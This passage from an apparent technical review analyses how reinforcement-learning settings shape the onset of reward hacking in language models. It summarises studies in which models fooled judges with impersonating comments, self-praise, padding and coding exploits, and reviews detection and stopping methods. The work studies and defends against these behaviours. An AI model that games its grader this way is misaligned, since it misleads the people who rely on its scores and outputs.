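N = (variance of the gradient from one sample) / (squared length of the true gradient)

The variance of a batch's gradient is the single-sample variance divided by the batch size B. If N is the batch size at which the noise and the signal are about equally large, the best step size is proportional to 1/(1 + N/B), and so is the progress per update at that step size.

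Suppose the noise scale N is 1,000. A batch of 250 needs five times the minimum number of updates but only 1.25 times the minimum number of samples. A batch of 4,000 needs 1.25 times the minimum updates and five times the minimum samples. When the batch size equals N, both are twice the minimum. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude across eight tasks, from image recognition to playing the video game Dota 2.

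The same definition can be applied to a hack on its own. If a share p of rollouts are hacks, and each pushes the weights in the same direction with the same strength, the variance of the push from one rollout is proportional to p(1 − p) and the square of its mean to p². The noise scale is (1 − p)/p, or about 1/p for small p, which gives about 1,000 samples when the hack makes up 0.1% of rollouts, 100 at 1% and 9 at 10%. A batch of 256 is well below the noise scale at 0.1% but above it at 1%. Larger batches can therefore speed up a hack's early growth if the learning rate rises with them, but they do little once the hack makes up a few percent of rollouts.

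A learning rate that works with one batch size can also fail with another. *h1* gives a lower bound on the expected improvement from one update:

improvement ≥ η‖∇J‖² · [1 − (Lη/2)(1 + 1/SNR)]

L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move, and the signal-to-noise ratio SNR equals B/N. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models for longer reasoning tasks, derives the bound for plain gradient steps. The bound turns negative when the learning rate η exceeds 2/(L(1 + N/B)). With N = 1,000, that limit is more than eight times higher for a batch of 1,024 than for a batch of 64.

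An earlier study had found that a constant learning rate was stable with large batches. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a constant rate with a batch size of 64 made the policy collapse immediately under every training method compared. Raising the rate gradually at the start and then lowering it along a cosine curve prevented the collapse.

### Matching the learning rate to the batch

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in a language model. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on maths problems, using 8 rollouts per prompt and 64 to 4,096 prompts per update. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size and recorded how long the model took to reach 77% accuracy on competition problems.

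| Prompts per update | Learning rate | Updates to 77% | Samples to 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 120 | 122,880 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 122,880 |
| 1,024 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 | 122,880 |
| 4,096 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 196,608 |
| 256 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ (not raised) | 100 | 204,800 |

With batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, accuracy depended on the number of samples and hardly at all on how they were divided into updates. Above that range, larger batches used samples less efficiently. Doubling the batch without raising the learning rate required 67% more samples.

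The square root comes from Adam. When noise dominates, a batch's typical gradient size is proportional to 1/√B. Adam divides by that size, so the useful part of each step grows with η√B. Keeping progress per sample constant requires η√B to grow in proportion to B, so η must grow with √B. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the batch should cut the number of updates to 1/√2, or 71%, of its previous value. The measured figure was between 75% and 83%. Gradient size shrank almost exactly as 1/√B up to 1,024 prompts, which suggests that noise dominated there.

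For a rare hack, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt at a fixed learning rate doubles the expected push toward the hack and halves the noise in the batch. Adam divides by the noise, so the hack could gain up to four times as much per update. At four times the gain, onset would take a quarter as many updates and the same number of samples. If Adam's division by the noise had no effect, onset would take about twice as many samples. A real run probably falls between these two cases.

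Li, Wang and colleagues also found that the model learned at about the same rate from 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each as from 64 prompts with 16 each. This is consistent with the stronger push from larger groups, because their program favoured prompts that the model solved about half the time, where the advantage of a success hardly depends on the group size. Their experiments measured accuracy, not hacking, and two runs with the same accuracy can produce different policies.

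### How the algorithm weights a success

Batch size can reverse the ranking of two algorithms. PPO's value model reduces the noise in the advantages, but its prediction errors can tilt the gradient in the wrong direction. Larger batches average out noise but leave the tilt in place. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe both effects with one formula. The expected cosine between a batch's gradient and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way, is about

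c/√(1 + N/B)

where c is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach. PPO usually has a lower noise scale N than GRPO, and often a lower c.

In tests on maths training with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. Agents working in a computer terminal needed larger batches, and GRPO caught up with PPO only at 2,048 samples per update. In simulated control tasks, the noise scale for GRPO grew from 144 to 4,032 when a running robot's task went from 5 actions to 200. The true gradient in these comparisons is the gradient of the training reward, so if that reward contains a loophole, a more accurate estimate of the gradient also follows the loophole more accurately.

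REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A lone success among failures therefore has an advantage of 1 whatever the group size, and the expected push towards a rare hack is p. With 16 rollouts per group, GRPO's push is √15 (about 3.9) times as strong, so this arithmetic suggests that GRPO would amplify rare hacks faster.

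RLOO led to more reward hacking in one direct comparison. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, to decide whether to answer or refuse a request. As a stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for any other output. A much larger model judged which outputs were hacks.

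- With GRPO, between 48% and 53% of outputs were hacks across model sizes.
- With RLOO, the figure was 67% to 68%.
- With DAPO, whose clipping lets a word's probability rise further than it falls, the figure was 67.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 48.5% for the 4-billion model and 45.5% for the 8-billion model.

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its division by the standard deviation, which dilutes extreme rewards. The arithmetic supports this. If only one rollout in a group of G contains the refusal phrase, its advantage under RLOO is 6, the full gap between the two rewards. Under GRPO its advantage is √(G − 1) whatever the gap, which is below 6 for groups of up to 36 rollouts. So GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage than RLOO does when rewards are 0 and 1, and a smaller one when one reward is extreme.

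However, Adam would cancel much of a uniform difference in scale, so the dilution may not be the whole explanation. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, RLOO also reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so GRPO may seem more resistant partly because it progresses more slowly towards the same hack. A fair comparison would measure hack rates at equal proxy reward, or train each algorithm at several learning rates.

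### Limiting the size or direction of updates

PPO's clip is meant to limit how far an update can move the policy, but it often has no effect in GRPO. If a run makes only one update from each batch before generating new rollouts, the probability ratio that the clip limits is exactly 1, so the clip never applies. The learning rate, the optimiser and any cap on the gradient's size then determine how far each update moves the policy.

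*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a different kind of limit, a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, who developed it, argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response makes a large difference to the score. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where the proxy should be more accurate. Each update works as follows:

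1. The program computes the gradient from the batch.
2. It takes a tiny trial step in that direction and computes the gradient again from the same rollouts.
3. The difference between the two gradients shows how the steepness is changing, and the program uses it to correct the original gradient.

The extra computation raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the rollouts took 7.4 seconds.

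Ackermann and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on grade-school maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. Without any penalty, a policy of the same size ended with 1.9% of its answers correct, down from 37.5% before training, and smaller policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. The larger policy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In the runs with the smaller policy and no penalty, the length of the gradient rose as hacking began, which might serve as a warning. Ackermann and colleagues caution that a hack at a flat peak in the reward would produce no such warning, and that the penalty could even encourage hacks of that kind. The gradient penalty worked best at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the other methods.

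This research suggests another way the learning rate could affect hacking. Ordinary gradient steps already favour flat regions slightly, because finite steps don't follow gradient flow exactly, and the effect grows with the learning rate. If hacks sit on sharp peaks, a higher learning rate should make them less likely, but the multiplication experiment showed the opposite. The two results are compatible if sharpness doesn't distinguish hacks from correct answers in that task, where each is a single string that earns the same reward. Nobody has yet shown which case is more typical of large language models.

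Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit the direction of updates instead. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole, then compared the main direction of the weight changes at updates 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. Under gradient flow, a different learning rate would not turn the path in this way, because it changes only the speed.

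Their method starts with a few steps of supervised training on clean examples and finds the main directions in which the weights moved. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. The table shows the gold reward:

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
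| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Sharpness-aware training and the gradient penalty both favour flat regions, and here they only delayed the collapse. Without intervention, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 updates. With 5 or 10 trusted directions, the model did not hack in the first 200 updates, and with one direction, the proxy reward had still not reached 0.9 after 400 updates.

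The gradient penalty prevented collapse in the judge experiment but not in this one. The loophole may have been easier to exploit here, and the learning rate of 10⁻⁵ was twice the rate that Ackermann and colleagues used with their penalty. Part of the delay from trusted directions may be slower learning overall, because the method discards much of every gradient. The method also needs clean training examples, and Deng, Huang and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

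## Does longer training always lead to hacking?

Longer training does not always lead to hacking. Under the growth laws, a hack that earns more reward than honest work eventually takes over once the model has sampled it, and a longer run gives the model more chances to sample it. But runs of similar length have ended differently. In some, quality peaked and then declined. In others, a hack spread quickly after hundreds of updates with little sign of it. Some finished with no hacking at all, and in one the model learned to hack and then stopped.

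### Peak and decline under a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge, which stayed the same throughout training, voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. An answer checker measured accuracy, but training did not use its results. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 66%, and soon passed it.

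Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. In a run that trained on the answer checker's verdicts instead of the judge's, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. One hack, inserting comments that impersonated the judge, appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the run. Hacking came sooner when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words.

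### More updates on new prompts or on old ones

Extra updates can use new prompts or sample fresh responses to old ones. PPO's repeated passes over stored responses can amplify a hack already present in them but cannot introduce a new one, because no new responses are sampled.

Whether repeated prompts help discovery depends on how general the hack is. If the hack works on every prompt, only the total number of rollouts matters. If it works on a single prompt, the model can find it only when that prompt comes up. With 16 rollouts per visit and a 0.1% chance of hacking per rollout, going from one visit to five raises the chance of finding the hack from 1.6% to 7.7%.

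Kenton and colleagues trained on a random 20% of their data and left the other settings unchanged, so each prompt appeared five times as often over the same number of updates. The training reward rose faster, but on held-out problems the reward rose more slowly after an initial period, and accuracy was worse.

They describe this as faster hacking, but part of it must be ordinary overfitting. The run trained on the answer checker had no judge to fool, yet it also scored higher on its training problems and lower on held-out ones. The smaller dataset hurt it more than it hurt the run with the judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does, perhaps because the same trick works on any question. If so, training on more prompts is a weak defence against that trick.

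### Did debate prevent hacking or only slow it?

In their debate method, the model writes a solution and then, in a second role, a critique arguing that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both before voting, and the critic earns one minus the solver's reward. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the answer checker's for much longer.

The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. If the learning rate changes only the speed of training, the model learned to write solutions at between an eighth and a quarter of the baseline's speed. A whole debate run would then train this skill no further than the first quarter of a baseline run, so comparing the two at the same update is unfair.

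Slower training alone does not explain the difference between the debate runs and the baseline. A run that was merely slow would reach the same peak as the baseline, but the debate runs reached a higher one and levelled off about 40% of the way through. However, a lower learning rate can also change which behaviour the model ends up with, as it did in the multiplication experiment. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so none of them tested the lower rate.

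### Late onset against reward models

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* reports some hacking that began much later. The experiments trained four starting models on helpful-dialogue prompts with three algorithms, including advantage actor-critic (A2C), which uses a value model as PPO does but omits PPO's clipping. The gold measure was the win rate against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

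The table gives the step at which the proxy reward and the win rate diverged, with the policy's learning rate in brackets. A step is one training prompt, not one update. In a collapse, the proxy reward itself falls steeply.

| Starting model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | From 10,000 (6 × 10⁻⁷) | 15,000, collapse from 17,000 (3 × 10⁻⁷) | Mild, late in the run (2 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Gemma2-9B | 1,500, collapse from 2,600 (3 × 10⁻⁷) | By 3,000, collapse from 3,400 (1.5 × 10⁻⁷) | Mild, from 3,400 (3 × 10⁻⁷) |
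| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,600, collapse from about 2,500 (2 × 10⁻⁷) | None (10⁻⁷) | From 1,700 (2 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None (2 × 10⁻⁷) | None (10⁻⁷) | None sustained (4 × 10⁻⁶) |

The longest runs covered half of the 43,000 prompts, so the models that hacked did so before seeing any prompt twice. The hacks were crude. For example, when asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, one model praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

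The runs on the three larger models lasted only about 4,300 prompts. The Gemma2-2B runs with PPO and A2C would also have shown no hacking if they had stopped at that length, so "none" in the table may only mean that hacking had not started yet.

For each model, the learning rate under A2C was half the rate under PPO. If halving the rate only slowed training, hacking should have started twice as late under A2C. It started 1.5 times as late on Gemma2-2B, and about twice as late or a little less on Gemma2-9B. On Llama it should have started at about 3,200 prompts, but none had appeared by 4,300. A lower rate therefore seems to delay onset, but the delay varied between models, and other differences between A2C and PPO may have contributed to it.

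Llama and Qwen used the same learning rate and run length under PPO, yet only Llama hacked. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy, because each reward model started from the same base model as the policy it scored. The learning rate warmed up over the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the larger models trained only for that long, so their later steps also had higher learning rates.

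### The same length with a better verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept the training recipe fixed and changed the verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and the verifier, a language model, decided which criteria a response met. Three stronger models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

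Every 25 updates, the researchers measured what share of the training verifier's newly credited criteria all three stronger graders rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies therefore received about as large a share of false credit, although the stronger graders gave them higher rewards.

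That reward peaked at update 250 for the smallest policy and update 200 for the middle one. For the largest, it was highest at update 400, the last checkpoint, so exploitation can grow for a whole run without a visible fall in quality. The smallest policy's score on HealthBench, a separate test based on physicians' rubrics, peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The run made five passes over its 12,519 prompts in just under 500 updates, so the HealthBench peak came after about two passes.

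With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and the same settings, the share of false credit on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The HealthBench score rose until update 350 and then leveled off. Exploitation grew with longer training only when the verifier was weak.

However, the finding of "no decline" depends on the choice of gold reward. When the three stronger models compared responses without a rubric, they preferred the starting model to the one trained with the better verifier on 78.4% of medical prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things a response should contain, so a policy could score higher by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

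### Sudden jumps after a quiet period

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, described abrupt changes of this kind before researchers studied them in language models. They trained agents on flawed rewards in simulated environments and varied the agents' capability, including their size and training time. They found what they called phase transitions, in which an agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at certain thresholds and the true reward fell sharply.

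Wang and colleagues saw similar jumps in language models. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response showed a chosen feature. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, where a value below 1 means the feature was less common in responses that did the task well.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
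|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite, reassuring tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular phrases | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Polite, reassuring tone | None | – |
| Health | Particular format | None | – |

Three of the eight runs had hacked by step 300, and six had by step 500. A developer who judged the self-praise bias after 400 steps would have thought it harmless.

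Features that tended to appear in responses with lower task scores took longest to spread. This fits the growth laws, because if responses with self-praise tend to score worse on the task, the lost task reward cancels part of the bonus and reduces the hack's advantage. The evidence is a correlation across six runs, and the order in which the features spread does not follow the pattern perfectly.

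Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In every hacking run except the one that rewarded a format, the share of responses with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps. The format hack, which was hard for the model to write, took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the bonus. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier. For the health phrases, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

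Wang and colleagues suggest that the two runs that showed no hacking would have done so with much more training, because the rewarded features were rare in those tasks. They did not test this.

### Runs that never hacked, and one that stopped

EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and the models hardly hacked unless told to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the rewards from a flawed verifier and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests. EleutherAI could only study runs within its budget, and much longer runs might have ended differently.

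How a model learns about an exploit can matter more than how long it trains. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models to reproduce an Anthropic study in which models learned to hack in production coding environments. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three loopholes.

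When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to hack at most of the KL penalty strengths tested. In another setting, the prompt left out the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. Both Olmo models learned to hack with each of two random seeds, while neither GPT-OSS model ever did. With both the documents and the prompt describing the loopholes, all four models hacked.

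GPT-OSS 120B can learn to hack without a prompt. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained it on a varied set of exploitable coding environments. It reliably learned to hack, as did Kimi K2.5, and both models also hacked in new environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS 120B most likely learned to hack in this setting because the varied environments contained exploits it could find for itself.

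Models can also stop hacking during training. In one of Golechha and colleagues' runs, Olmo 32B learned to hack and then lost the behaviour, and some models lost it and then learned it again. The growth laws do not account for this, but noisy updates or shared weights could explain it.

### Reward-seeking over one long run

Developers have published little about how hacking changes with more reinforcement learning compute. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, provides the closest evidence. It tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training.

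The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and the company's leadership wants the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The difference in how often the copies use a style measures how far the model follows the grader. This difference tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described two authorities and neither was a grader, the difference stayed near zero.

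Reward-seeking in this sense differs from hacking. A model can hack out of narrow habit, without any belief about a grader, and a model that follows its grader can behave well when the grader is good. But the two seem related, since the measure rose from 33 to 86 points on one coding feature in a version of GPT-OSS 120B that another group had trained to hack. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because every leading laboratory is scaling up reinforcement learning, and they recommend checking for it during training. Their result covers one run, and they did not report how often its checkpoints hacked.

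### Stopping early without a gold reward

A developer with a gold reward can keep the checkpoint where that reward peaks. The proxy reward is no substitute, because in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs it was highest at the last checkpoint or within 25 updates of it. A KL penalty can act like early stopping, but the developer then has to choose its strength instead of a stopping point.

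The harm from stopping training late varies widely. In the rubric runs with the weak verifier, choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward lowered the stronger graders' reward by 0.45% to 1.81%. In the PPO run on Gemma2-9B, the win rate fell to zero soon after the collapse began, about 1,100 prompts after the start of hacking.

One option is to find the peak in a pilot run with expensive labels and stop later runs at the same update. However, Deng and colleagues showed experimentally that runs with identical settings can start to hack at quite different times, so the stopping point would need a wide safety margin.

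Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalisation gap. They compute it at each checkpoint:

1. They put the rubric in the prompt and sample ten responses per question from the policy.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the same policy gives each response, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
3. They subtract the first figure from the second and average over all responses.

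This measure is normally negative. A value near zero means that the policy already writes much the same without seeing the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the stronger graders' reward. Stopping training at the measure's peak lost at most 0.13% of that reward across the three policy sizes.

The signal can miss gaps in the rubric, because the signal and the graders' reward both depend on it. In the runs with the better verifier, the signal kept improving to the last checkpoint, although graders without the rubric preferred the starting model.

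*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* takes another approach and changes the reward so that its curve levels off. If r is the reward model's score for a response and r_ref its score for a response from the starting policy, the training reward is

1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

The modified reward lies between 0 and 1 and flattens as r grows, so very high scores bring little extra reward. In the PPO experiments, the win rate was still high when the reward curve began to flatten, which makes the plateau a possible point to stop training, but stopping there is not reliable in every setting. With GRPO on Llama, the win rate still fell as the reward rose, though it ended at about 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the unmodified reward.

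Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could tell when hacking began from the training log alone. The agent read prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores, and could compare different points in training. Across six test runs, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and the slow format hack accounted for 82 of the 120 steps of total error. The analysis cost about five cents per run. The agent worked on finished logs, where it could see the full hack and search backwards. This would help a developer choose which saved checkpoint to return to, but the experiment does not show that the agent could detect a hack in time to stop a run. All six runs contained a hack, so the experiment does not measure false alarms either.

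To get a warning before reward hacking begins, EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would use an exploit while the exploit was still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits and started the original model's responses with the copy's reasoning, which made exploits more common. They then corrected the count for how unlikely the original model was to write those openings itself. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, so they cannot serve as absolute hack rates.

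Kenton and colleagues argue for using a training method whose performance stays at its peak, so that it matters less when training stops. Their debate runs achieved this, but only after they limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic learned a hack of its own. The judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem.

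## Which predicts onset best: KL distance, updates or samples?

A good predictor has the same value at onset regardless of the training recipe. If hacking always began at a KL distance of 3 nats, a developer could change the learning rate or batch size and still know when to stop training. Nobody appears to have published a study that compares KL distance, updates and samples as predictors while varying both settings, so the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

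### Three imagined runs

Three hypothetical runs share the same model, prompts and loophole. The reference run uses 256 samples per update and starts to hack at update 100, after 25,600 samples. The half-rate run has half the learning rate. The large-batch run has the reference learning rate but uses 1,024 samples per update. The table gives the update at which each run would start to hack if hacking always began at the same value of a given quantity.

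| Run | Constant updates | Constant samples | Constant KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half-rate | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Large-batch | 100 | 25 | 100 |

The KL column is based on the assumption that d, the square root of the KL distance, grows in proportion to the learning rate times the number of updates. In the half-rate run, d then grows half as much per update, so the run needs twice as many updates to reach the same d.

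The assumption is weaker for the large-batch run. When noise dominates the gradient, the useful part of an Adam step grows with the learning rate times the square root of the batch size. The large-batch run would then move twice as far per update and reach the same KL at about update 50. If the developer also doubled this run's learning rate, following the square root of the batch size, it would reach that KL at update 25, after 25,600 samples. A fixed KL and a fixed number of samples would then predict the same onset, so an experiment that scales the learning rate this way cannot show which is the better predictor.

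### The least KL a hack can cost

KL distance does guarantee one thing. Sort all responses into hacks and everything else. Merging responses into categories can only reduce the KL distance between two distributions, so the distance for the whole policy is at least the distance for the two categories. If the hack's share rises from p0 to p, that is

p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0))

For p = ½ this becomes −½ ln(4·p0·(1 − p0)). The policy reaches this minimum only if all other responses keep their relative frequencies.

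| Baseline hack rate | Least KL when 2% of responses are hacks | Least KL when 50% are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 nats | 2.76 nats |
| 1% | 0.004 nats | 1.61 nats |
| 10% | already past 2% | 0.51 nats |

A run with a KL distance below 2.76 nats therefore cannot have reached t50 for a hack with a baseline of 0.1%, at any learning rate or batch size. This limit applies to the KL of whole responses, summed over tokens, so for 300-token responses it is about 0.009 nats per token.

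The limit depends on the baseline, which is uncertain. For Prime Intellect's "Tuesday", plausible baselines of 0.004% and 0.9% give limits of 4.4 and 1.7 nats respectively, and only the 1.7-nat limit is safe to rely on. The limit is also of little use for the 2% criterion, which a hack can meet after a barely measurable change in the policy.

Above the limit, KL distance doesn't predict when hacking will start, because changes that affect neither reward also add to it. Suppose the starting model makes four independent choices, each with even odds between two equally good phrasings, and training happens to make it always choose the same phrasing in each case. This adds 4 ln 2, or 2.77 nats, about the same as raising a hack's rate from 0.1% to 50% of responses.

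Gradient noise also adds to the KL distance. Suppose each update moves d by 0.01 in a steady direction and by 0.1 in a random one. After k updates, the KL distance is about 0.0001k² + 0.01k. At update 100 it is 2 nats, half of it from noise. A batch four times as large would cut the random part to a quarter, so the KL distance would be only 1.25 nats after the same progress in the steady direction. Even if that progress alone determined onset, the KL distance at onset would depend on the batch size.

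For a rare hack, some of the KL at onset comes from the hack itself. Two recipes may both show about 3 nats at t50 because the spread of the hack alone contributes at least 2.76 nats. That agreement would not help predict onset, because this part of the KL accumulates only as the hack spreads.

The limit is lower for a higher baseline, but models with higher baselines do not always hack sooner. In coding runs by Deng and colleagues, a policy that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach t50 than one that hacked less.

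### The same KL with different outcomes

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) come closest among published work to a joint test of learning rate and KL distance. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO and a reward model. Most runs used an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for less predictable text, instead of a KL penalty. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries with reference summaries.

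- At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models quickly overoptimised, whatever the size of the bonus.
- At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models trained stably.
- The 2.8-billion model overoptimised at 10⁻⁷ and even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, a twentieth of the highest rate.

The 2.8-billion model became unstable at KL distances similar to those where the other two were still stable. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that how much KL a model can tolerate depends on the model. Gao and colleagues had found almost the same peak for their two policy sizes, but they held the reward model fixed. Çağatan and Akgün say reward models usually start from the policy's own weights, so their three sizes probably had three different proxies. They also ran each setting only once, so the 2.8-billion model's odd behaviour could be chance.

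The same KL can also correspond to two different policies within one run, because KL does not always rise steadily. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL for a standard run in which KL rose too far and then fell as training converged. A rule that stops training at a fixed KL would stop such a run while KL was still rising, possibly too early.

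### Large rewards at almost no distance

The bound above limits how common a hack can be at a given KL, but not how much reward rare hacks can bring in. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxy rewards that equal the true quality of a response plus an error. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, then for any average reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy within that limit earns a higher average reward.

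The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of responses scoring above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Because each of these responses scores more than t, the average reward rises by at least about c. As t grows, their share shrinks and the KL distance approaches zero.

For example, suppose the starting model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which makes its average reward 1.5, and let c be 10.

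| Threshold | Share above threshold, before | Share above threshold, after | Rise in average reward | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 in 51,000 | 27% | 14.6 | 2.3 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15.0 | 0.002 nats |

If the top-scoring responses score highly because of the error, the gold reward does not improve in any row. In the last row, about 90% of the proxy reward comes from one response in 10,000. Neither a KL monitor nor a hack-rate criterion would detect this.

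However, training can reinforce only responses it has sampled. In a run of 51,200 samples, the starting model would produce about one response scoring above 37 and essentially none above 1,000. With only the responses such a run could find, the gain requires a KL distance of about 2.3 nats, not 0.002. Later updates could gradually reach more extreme scores, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics.

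They also tested whether the scores from real reward models are heavy-tailed. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Because random sampling misses extreme scores, they also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward and have a KL distance of 13.35 nats, because the chat model would almost never write that string.

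When the reward distribution has light tails, a small KL distance limits the gain in average reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, such as a pass-or-fail test, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to √(KL/2), or 0.1 at a distance of 0.02 nats. Extreme scores at tiny KL distances are therefore a risk with unbounded reward models but not with test suites.

KL distance does not reliably predict onset even when the reward error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Gold reward still fell in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the error and quality were not independent.

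### Other measures of distance

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence. This is the average ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before, taken over the trained policy's responses, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it gives much less weight to very large increases.

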